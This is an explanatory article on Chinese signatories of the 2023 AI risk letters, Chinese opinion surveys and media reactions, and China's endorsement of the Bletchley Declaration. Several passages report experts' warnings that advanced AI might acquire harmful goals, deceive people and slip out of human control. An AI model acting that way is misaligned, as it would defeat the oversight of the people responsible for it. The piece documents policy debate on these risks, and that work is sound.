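# Chinese signatories of the 2023 AI risk statements and China at the Bletchley Park summit

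## Which Chinese scientists signed the 2023 statements, and what did they endorse?

In the spring of 2023, two American nonprofits published open letters about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The pause letter, from the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The CAIS statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the well-known signatories worked in North America or Britain, but a handful worked in China, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. That November, the Chinese government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding text on AI risk that 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at a summit in England.

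Chinese professors, government representatives and regulators acted on AI in different capacities, so their actions don't form a single story of "China" beginning to worry about it. The professors, who acted first, committed only themselves when they signed letters. A vice-minister at a summit speaks for the government, and the regulators who write the rules for Chinese AI companies have purposes of their own.

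### The two texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, and the institute released it about a week later. It called on every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies would not agree to one. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". It also asked policymakers to set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

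The Future of Life Institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter's demand did not affect existing products and concerned only "a very small pool of actors". Its staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else learned of the letter when invited to sign it.

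That small pool almost certainly contained no Chinese company. In November, Henshall and Gordon (2023) reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that the Chinese search company Baidu's chatbot still trailed ChatGPT. So a Chinese researcher who signed in March was in practice asking American firms to stop, although the wording would also have applied to any Chinese firm that caught up within the six months.

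The one-sentence CAIS statement followed on 30 May. As quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies. It sets no threshold or deadline and requires no one to act. The statement was deliberately brief. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisation wanted to show how many of them shared that concern.

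A text as short as the CAIS statement could attract people who would never have backed a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it, whereas Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess* found nobody from OpenAI on the pause letter. Signing the CAIS statement therefore shows that a person ranks extinction among the gravest risks, but not whether they want to slow AI down or who they think should regulate it. People who signed the pause letter were supporting a specific policy, though the Future of Life Institute conceded that not all of them agreed with everything in the letter.

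### Who signed the CAIS statement

At launch, TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, named three Chinese experts among the more than 370 signatories: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan. The Center's press release mentioned "AI professors from Chinese universities" without naming them, and said staff had verified signatures by email or personal contact. The list has grown since, and at least nine people on it could be counted as Chinese signatories.

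| Signatory | Post on the Center's list | In TechNode's launch report |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Professor and dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University | Yes |
| Jianyi Zhang | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | No |
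| Cai Hengjin | Professor of computer science, Wuhan University | No |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive, Concordia AI | No |
| Hongwei Qin | Research director, SenseTime | No |
| Hongyi Zhang | Research scientist, ByteDance | No |
| Alvin Wang Graylin | China president, HTC | No |

Two of these people, Jianyi Zhang and Graylin, clearly joined the list later. They are now listed just below Zhan, but they are not there in a copy of the Center for AI Safety page archived on 31 May 2023, the day after launch. The others are listed much further down, and TechNode may have missed them.

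The number of Chinese signatories depends on how "Chinese" is defined. Five are academics at mainland institutions. Including Tse makes six, since Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation. The two company researchers bring the total to eight, though ByteDance employs people in many countries and the list does not give a city. Graylin ran the Chinese business of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics maker, so he could reasonably be included or left out. Three more signatories teach at universities in Hong Kong.

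Nationality is the worst rule for counting Chinese signatories, because the Center does not record it. It might also exclude the most prominent one, Zhang Ya-Qin. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item from his institute, lists him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a category for scientists who are not Chinese citizens.

The several hundred names that the Center displays do not include Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua dean and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. No head of a Chinese AI company is listed either, whereas the Western signatories included both leading professors and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The closest Chinese equivalent to these executives was Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had since left for a university.

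### Who signed the pause letter, and why

The pause letter's early list of signatures does not reliably show who in China supported it. Vice found that impostors had signed as Altman, as Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, and as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, before the Future of Life Institute cleaned up the list. The institute admitted that some names had been added "incorrectly and maliciously", and blamed a leak before the planned release. It now checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has a staff member review each signature.

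Public explanations are safer evidence. Five people explained their positions in April 2023 in the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, and their reasons had surprisingly little in common. Communications Today's reprint, *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, includes all five names.

Cai Hengjin, the Wuhan professor who also signed the CAIS statement, was the most alarmed. He told the paper that some people had thought humanity had decades or centuries before AI outgrew it, but "we only have a couple of years". He said people could not simply pray that a stronger AI would keep its compassion for humans. He proposed that they use the remaining time to "evolve with it side by side in the metaverse" and teach it to be good.

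Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at the Nanjing University of Science and Technology, signed the letter although he did not agree with everything in it. He wanted "a better system to coordinate LLM development activities across big companies" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT). He expected the new models to raise productivity and destroy many jobs. Zhao Yaxiong, who runs the software start-up Tricorder Observability, saw a warning sign in researchers letting ChatGPT grade papers about chatbots, because they were already letting AI judge human work. Chen Yongli, founder of the start-up Edgenesis, also warned against taking ChatGPT's power lightly.

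Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, was concerned with homework. The university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it settled on a policy. "We're not banning this forever," Ngan said. The university's pause applied to the use of an existing product, which the letter had expressly excluded from its own.

Of the five, only Cai talked at length about AI escaping human control. The others worried about employment, assessment and disorderly competition, and saw the letter as a convenient way to ask for more care. Five people who agreed to an interview are not a representative sample of the Chinese signatories, but their answers are a reason not to assume that every signatory feared catastrophe.

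### Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin

Zeng Yi signed both statements, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the quotations it selected favor that view, but those from Zeng are consistent with what he has said elsewhere.

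He works on brain-inspired AI at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. He is also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, sits on China's national committee for the governance of new-generation AI, and has advised the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization, according to SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a profile for a conference in Singapore. Within a week of the pause letter's release, his team was gathering other people's views on it for the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023).

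In a briefing to the UN Security Council in July 2023, less than two months after the CAIS statement, Zeng said that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He attributed the long-term risk to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect, because "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In a March 2024 interview, he predicted that such a system "will see humans as humans see ants".

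Zeng explained the reasoning more fully in February 2026, in a conversation with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). Developers currently give a model its values through human feedback, in which people rate its answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Zeng thinks this method will probably fail for superintelligence. He expects such a system to become something like a living being with its own consciousness, so he would rather have it develop "moral intuition, empathy and altruism on its own" than obey rules from outside. Meanwhile, he thinks it is better to "slow down a bit". His claim about consciousness is contestable, but the case for worry does not depend on it, because a system with no inner life could also pursue the wrong goal very competently. Zeng also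 says that small mismatches between a system's goals and human values could grow into catastrophe.

Zhang Ya-Qin came from industry, joining Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research as founding dean after working at Baidu. His signature is in some ways the more telling of the two, because he is clearly neither a philosopher of AI nor an opponent of the technology. Explaining his position in October 2023, he said it was crucial for governments and companies to "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering", where frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

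### From one sentence to a prohibition

Zhang's remark came from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. He convened the meeting with Yao, Bengio and Russell at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. The signatories of the joint statement included Zhang, Yao, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI.

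This text was far more demanding than the CAIS statement. In the version published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the scientists asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and independent audits of frontier developers. They wanted red lines that, if crossed, would lead to the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies. They also said leading developers should spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

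They also published it in both English and Chinese. In English, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese sentence is blunter, with 将 (*jiang*, "will") where the English has "may", so by this small check the Chinese participants had not softened the message for readers at home.

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a paper with 24 authors, came out in the same weeks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* identified four notable Chinese thinkers among them: Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin; Xue Lan, a dean and AI governance specialist at Tsinghua; and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. The paper warns that autonomous systems might acquire harmful goals, deceive people and slip irreversibly out of human control, with "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity" as the worst outcome. Its recommendations overlap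 with those from Ditchley Park, including the one-third share for safety and ethics. Yao was not on the list of CAIS signatories in May, but by the end of October he had signed two longer and more specific texts on the same danger, so disbelief is unlikely to explain his absence.

At the second dialogue, in Beijing in 2024, the participants made the red lines more specific. Hi-Network's *Western and Chinese researchers identify red lines to prevent AI existential risks*, which relies on the *Financial Times*, mentions making bioweapons and launching cyberattacks, as well as a comparison with the Cold War effort to avert nuclear war. Zeng signed there and again in Venice later that year, according to the signatory pages of *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that was training large models, joined in Venice. Yao and Geoffrey Hinton,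 another Turing Award winner, led a fourth meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further than a six-month pause. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable. More than 134,000 people have signed. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among them, and the institute confirmed Yao's signature in its newsletter.

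The newsletter also listed a "Peng Zhang" among executives of AI companies, without naming the company. The chief executive of Zhipu AI has that name. If they are the same person, the head of a Chinese AI developer had finally signed one of these appeals, and the most radical of them. It is unclear whether Zeng signed. His February 2026 interview was about this statement and he plainly sympathised with it, but *China Daily* introduced him as a researcher, not as a signatory.

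Public activity continued in 2026 but shifted towards nearer dangers. Yao and Zhang attended the fifth dialogue in London in April. The declaration they signed there, as summarised in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), is mainly about criminals and terrorists. It warned that people with little technical skill would within a year have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and that biological misuse was not far behind. Loss of control over autonomous systems appears towards the end, as one of several broader challenges.

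On 29 April, Zeng and Xue Lan joined a panel on Capitol Hill by video at the invitation of the American senator Bernie Sanders (Wong, 2026, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*). The other guests were Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist David Krueger. Zeng said that scientists had neither the evidence nor "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough not to bring catastrophic risk". Xue complained that existing agreements on AI were fragmented.

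### Did they need permission?

China's leading universities and its Academy of Sciences belong to the state, so a sceptic may suspect that professors there sign foreign appeals only after officials have agreed. If so, the signatures would be part of Chinese diplomacy and not evidence of what scientists think.

Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, voiced a version of this suspicion to Henshall and Gordon in November 2023. He was talking about "Managing AI Risks", published days before the summit, rather than the spring letters. He said that Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, so the timing was "very interesting", and he would not be surprised if the authors had "cleared what they were going to do with some officials". If they had, Drexel thought, Beijing might be worried about advanced AI, or might be using the safety discussion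 to buy time for its own developers.

This was a guess, and he phrased it as one. The article cites no official, signatory or document to support it, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. Xue and Gao both sat on the science ministry's expert committee for AI governance, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls Xue an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Men in such positions could easily have asked, but they would also have had a good idea of what officials would tolerate, and so less need to ask.

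The suspicion is much harder to believe for the pause letter. Its known signatories in China and Hong Kong include two start-up founders and an associate professor in Nanjing, who gave interviews only days or weeks after the letter's release. They talked about job losses, student homework and coaching AI in the metaverse. Their answers would presumably have been more uniform if they had cleared them with the authorities.

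There is good evidence that the Chinese authorities tolerated the signing, which is weaker than permitting it. Zeng signed both letters in 2023 and still held his seat on the national committee in 2025, by which time he also headed a new safety institute in Beijing. The state-run *Global Times* printed his Security Council speech the day after the meeting. Tsinghua advertises its deans' signatures on its website. This evidence doesn't prove that anybody approved a text beforehand, and it comes from people whose signing caused no trouble. Scientists who were refused permission, or who didn't sign because they decided against asking for it, would not appear on any list.

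Yao is absent from the May statement but prominent in October, just before a summit that Beijing had decided to attend. The change has many possible explanations. Officials may have given a signal in between, nobody may have invited him in May, or he may have preferred a text he had helped to write.

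## How were the letters received in China beyond those who signed?

After Zeng Yi signed the pause letter, two centers he directs, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and the Center for Long-term AI, put an anonymous questionnaire online asking other people in China what they thought of it. By 4 April 2023, six days after the letter's release, 566 people had answered.

### Zeng's survey

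Opinion on a pause split roughly into thirds. Of the respondents, 27.39% supported a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a further 5.65% wanted to stop all research on large models for six months. Another 30.57% opposed a pause, and 29.51% thought one would not work. But 90.81%, including most of those who opposed a pause, said every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance.

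People who worked on large models were more likely to oppose a pause (45.71% did), but 81.43% of them supported the mandatory framework. Zeng's team also described the 45.71% as the share of all opponents who worked on large models. That must be a mistake, because no whole number of the 173 opponents gives that percentage. Both figures fit a group of 70 people, so the results for "the industry" probably come from about that many respondents.

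Supporters of a pause wrote about misuse, unemployment, the destruction of humanity and models that nobody could explain. Some thought AI was moving faster than anyone could regulate it. Many opponents said that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, or that China could govern AI without stopping it. Others thought a real halt was impossible, and one respondent called the appeal "just a show". A few opposed the pause because they thought large models were overrated and did not want the state to favour them in its funding.

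These results don't measure Chinese public opinion. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and 92.05% of them already knew about giant AI models. Zeng, the lead author, had also signed the letter, and people who shared his concerns may have been more likely to fill in his questionnaire. If so, a third is too high an estimate of support, though Zeng deserves some credit for publishing a result that did little to help his own side. The 90.81% figure is not very impressive, because it is easy to favour ethics when the question specifies no particular rule, regulator or cost.

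### Elite students and American adults

A year later, in April 2024, Corvino and Li put a similar question to 1,028 students, about half at Tsinghua and half at Peking University. They recruited through online platforms open only to current students and paid each respondent a few yuan. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published the results in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024).

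More students opposed a six-month worldwide pause than supported one. Although 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Most (60.7%) did not believe AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

Only 17.32% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and they ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics as a possible cause of human extinction. But when they were asked which AI risks concerned them most, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance. These answers are compatible, since a student can think extinction unlikely and still consider it the worst thing AI might do.

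Corvino and Li compared their results with Zeng's and with two American polls.

| Survey | Respondents | What the pause covered | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng's institutes, April 2023 | 566 volunteers in China | Systems above GPT-4, or all large-model research | 33.04% | 30.57%, plus 29.51% who thought it would not work |
| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | 1,028 students at two Beijing universities | Large-scale AI systems, worldwide | 35.16% | 43.29% |
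| YouGov, 2023 | People in the United States | Certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | American adults | The letter's proposal, with "some" technology leaders as signatories | 51% | 25% |

Americans appear much more supportive of a pause, but some of the gap surely comes from how the questions were asked. Rethink Priorities told people about the letter and its prominent supporters, whereas the question to the students mentioned neither. Zeng's respondents could answer that a pause would be ineffective, and without that option many of them would have had to choose between supporting and opposing it. The American polls also sampled the general population in the months when the letter was in the news. Students at Stanford and MIT might have been a fairer comparison for those at Tsinghua, and might have been just as reluctant to pause.

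On one question, which the students' survey copied word for word from Rethink Priorities, the contrast was reversed. While 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, only 49.12% of the students said the same, although another fifth were neutral or uncertain. Like the students, the Americans ranked AI last among similar causes of extinction. These results don't support a simple division between Americans who fear AI and Chinese people who do not.

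The students may also have censored themselves. They gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, and their support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches what Beijing prefers. Corvino and Li acknowledge that they could not fully control for self-censorship. The answers about a pause are probably more candid, because students had no obvious official position to repeat.

Even sincere optimism about AI can be hard to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. A 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that such polls cannot distinguish enthusiasm from fear of being left behind. It traces that fear to the 1990s, when more than 24 million workers lost jobs in China's state sector and people learned to treat each economic upheaval as the "last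 bus" they had to catch or be stranded. Someone with this attitude may call AI beneficial mainly because refusing it seems impossible. No survey has tested this interpretation directly, but it would help explain why so many of Zeng's respondents thought a pause was futile.

### Companies and newspapers

Chinese companies rejected the pause letter within a day of its release. On 30 March, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, wrote on the social media platform Weibo that Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4 and that it was too early to worry about the risks. Liu (2023) reported in *360 Security Group founder says it's too early to worry about risks* that Zhou considered failing to develop such models the biggest security risk. Qihoo 360 was working on its own model.

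Zhou wanted China to catch up even though he expected something close to what the letter's supporters feared. Jiang reports in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI* that Zhou predicted in the same post that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would "develop consciousness, and even evolve into a new species". Zhou also wrote that nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems this would raise.

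Executives at the Boao Forum for Asia, a conference of business and political leaders, were no more receptive that day. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech-technology company iFlytek, said, "We are not willing to see a stop or slowdown" (China Daily, 2023). Shen Dou of Baidu believed Chinese companies should act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much. Their hostility is a little surprising, because a pause at OpenAI would have given their companies time to catch up. Perhaps they worried that Chinese regulators would want a pause in China too.

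State-run newspapers took different positions on the letter. On 30 March, Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) quoted Zhou in its headline and cited a quantum researcher in Shanghai who also opposed the letter. Four days later, China Daily's unsigned commentary *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) backed the letter outright, calling a suspension of giant AI systems "the only way" to keep high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. Both articles appeared in English, so they are poor evidence of what Chinese readers were told, but their disagreement suggests that editors had no instructions on the subject.

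On 12 May, the Shanghai daily *Wen Hui Bao* gave a full page to the argument for a pause. In an interview there, *对话曾毅* ("A Conversation with Zeng Yi"), Shen (2023) asked Zeng why he thought a pause was necessary. He replied that companies were all building large models, but few said how they would prevent the risks. He said six months would be better than no preparation, but not long enough.

Liang Zheng, a vice-dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, was calmer. He told Shen that engineers had put brakes on cars before selling them in large numbers and were still adding safety features, such as airbags, a century later. He admitted that AI was moving unusually fast, but thought governments had responded in reasonable time. The car analogy works only if early accidents are small enough to learn from, and people worried about extinction deny that they will be.

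By June, Zeng was presenting the letters in terms that an advocate of development could accept. In *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), a *Global Times* article republished by his International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, he wrote that neither the pause letter nor the CAIS statement was "aimed at impeding the development of AI" and that both sought to make it steady and healthy. This description is generous to the pause letter, which asked laboratories to stop training their best models. He conceded that perhaps only a minority had signed, but expected the majority to follow.

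### How Chinese media cover later Western warnings

Chinese interest in Western arguments about AI continued after the letters. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, analysed 61 mainland sources that discussed four more recent essays. The essays included "AI 2027", a scenario in which the US and China race to build superintelligence, and "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Duff estimates that Chinese coverage of each of these two had over a million readers. The study did not cover the 2023 letters, so it shows only how Chinese media treat this kind of writing now.

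Of the 61 sources, 85% were neutral, taking no position on the essay's content. Duff calls the pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement". The seriousness is clear enough, but a neutral summary is little evidence of whether its writer or readers agree.

The summaries were also incomplete. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. Some softened or cut passages about the Chinese Communist Party. A headhunting firm's translation of Amodei's essay replaced the Party with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. Duff thinks editors and contributors probably made these cuts themselves, since the originals are freely accessible in China and some sources discussed the subject openly.

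The pause letter and the CAIS statement don't mention China, so they needed no such editing and were probably easier to discuss on their merits.

### Chinese views on slowing down in 2026

An essay that did attack China got a much harsher reception in September 2026. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued for slowing development of new models. He also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", the training of one model on the outputs of another. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering".

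In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) dispute some observers' conclusion that China had rejected cooperation on safety altogether. They point out that Chinese media covered the calls for a slowdown that summer from Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, while the government made no official statement. Beijing reacted only when somebody combined the proposal with an attack on the Party, and then its criticism was overwhelmingly about the attack. The timing supports this reading, although silence in June and July is not evidence that officials liked the idea.

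Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy specialists about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown was feasible. Some influential policy figures told them in conversation that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response. Outsiders cannot check how many such people there are or how far they would go. Sheehan and Zhuang say that the wider community "is in no way embracing pacing".

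The distrust extends to people who build the models. A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, went viral in September. Irene Zhang (2026) translated it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expects AI to match his specialised programming within a year. He keeps working on AI because he thinks other companies' models would end his career even if he slacked off. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. This reasoning is common in any race, and a slowdown that left Anthropic ahead would not address it.

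Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 pause letter, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* In a 2025 interview, he instead argued for strengthening safeguards without weakening AI's capabilities. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. In principle, this could require a slowdown whenever safety research falls behind, but he presents it as a reason to do more safety work. Both positions resemble the majority view in Zeng's survey, that AI should be governed but not stopped.

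In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*. Meanwhile, Zhipu AI, whose chief scientist had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

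## What did China agree to at Bletchley Park, and why did it take part?

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023, when 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed on a text about the dangers of frontier AI. Unlike the professors, executives and students who argued over the letters, he could make commitments for the Chinese state.

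### The invitation

Britain invited China in September, just after the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had visited Beijing. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* quotes him arguing that Britain could not protect its public "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". The timing was awkward, because news had recently broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China.

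Some specialists also saw a longer-term reason to invite China. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* records their discussion before the summit. Several pointed out that rich democracies were likely to discuss AI without China in groups such as the OECD and the G7. They thought Beijing's policy might still be open to influence, but that China would be more inclined to reject principles that Western states had begun writing without it. One participant did not want China at the summit.

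The dispute over China's invitation peaked on 26 October. That morning, LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported that the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said China had accepted. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, defended the invitation the same morning in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He also read out the CAIS statement in full, but told his audience not to lose sleep over it.

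After the speech, a letter emerged in which Liz Truss, briefly prime minister the year before, asked Sunak to withdraw the invitation. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control" and that nobody could reasonably expect it "to abide by anything agreed at this kind of summit", according to City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*.

China's attendance was still in doubt four days later. The United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China on 17 October, and according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), Beijing seemed to be keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute.

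In the end China sent a delegation. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, had signed the CAIS statement. It lists only organisations, so it does not show whether Zeng Yi attended for the Academy. Tsinghua University is not on the list, although two of its deans had just convened the first IDAIS meeting near Oxford.

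### Wu's speech

Wu spoke at the opening session, where he shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. Her department had issued the new chip controls two weeks earlier.

Some of what Wu said resembled the scientists' statements. "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control," he told the summit, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). He also called for a risk-based testing system. Both proposals were already official policy, so Wu was not just being polite to his hosts. Matt Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) traces the language about human control to ethical norms that an expert committee of Wu's ministry issued in 2021. Concordia AI found both proposals in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced on 18 October.

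The rest of the speech was about access to AI. In their Reuters report, Coulter, Sandle and James quote him as saying that all countries, large or small, had "equal rights to develop and use AI". He wanted governments to share knowledge and make AI available to the public "on open source terms".

Bill Drexel, the Washington analyst who suspected that officials had cleared the scientists' October paper, told Henshall and Gordon that both points hinted at tensions with the United States. He thought the line about equal rights alluded to the chip controls, and given the timing, he is probably right. He noted that China benefits from open release, while some in the West were moving away from it for fear of misuse. Open release also fits poorly with Wu's demand for human control, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it.

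*China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from China's official news agency Xinhua, describes the delegation promoting Xi's initiative and asking for a larger role for developing countries, but does not mention the Declaration. Chinese readers could still learn about it from Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明* ("The First Global AI Declaration"), which reported that 28 countries and the EU agreed that AI posed a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity.

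### What the Declaration contains

That summary slightly overstates the official text, the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the best then available, and some specialised systems that could do harm. They say there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and are especially concerned about the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

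The declaration says the harm could come from people who misuse a model, or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is diplomatic language for loss of control. This was probably the most significant phrase in the text for China, because the government was accepting, in a document the United States also agreed to, that an AI system might cause grave harm that nobody intended.

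The signatories promised much less than this diagnosis might suggest. They resolved to cooperate, to support a network of research on frontier safety and to keep talking. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies". Each government would write its own policy and could take account of "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times. Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the governments only "encourage" them to be open about their plans.

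The declaration contains no deadline, capability threshold, inspection or penalty, and Sheehan notes that it placed no new requirements on its signatories. It would therefore be hard to show that any government had broken it, including China, which Truss had warned would not keep its word.

China signed a Declaration that endorses human rights and privacy, although Sihao Huang, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Henshall and Gordon that China's use of computer vision for domestic surveillance was "somewhat counter" to the values in many agreements it signs. In return, China got a passage its delegation had asked for, on closing the digital divide and helping developing countries. The Declaration does not include Wu's other requests, for open-source release and an equal right to develop AI.

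Set against the CAIS statement phrase by phrase, the Declaration is more cautious almost everywhere.

| CAIS statement | Closest wording in the Declaration | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Mitigating" | "identify, understand and as appropriate act" | Study comes first, and action is at each government's discretion |
| "the risk of extinction" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear |
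| "from AI" | "the 'frontier' of AI" | Mainly the most capable general-purpose models |
| "should be a global priority" | "especially urgent" | The urgent task is to understand the risks and the possible responses |
| "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" | None | No comparison with other dangers |

"Catastrophic" could cover extinction, but it could also describe a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals, so a government could sign the Declaration even if it thought the idea of human extinction from AI was absurd. The Declaration is more informative in one respect, however, because its signatories explain how the harm might come about.

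There is no public evidence that anybody proposed the word "extinction" for the Bletchley Declaration or objected to it, so it would be wrong to assume that China weakened the wording. The British hosts knew the stronger wording of the CAIS statement, which Sunak had quoted less than a week before the summit, but he had also called losing control of AI one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

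News reports disagree about the number of signatories mainly because some count the EU as a country. The Declaration originally listed 28 countries and the EU, and the UK government (2023) described it that way in its press release, but Henshall and Gordon wrote of "29 countries". New Zealand joined in October 2024, so the total is now 29 countries and the EU.

### Where was Wu on the second day?

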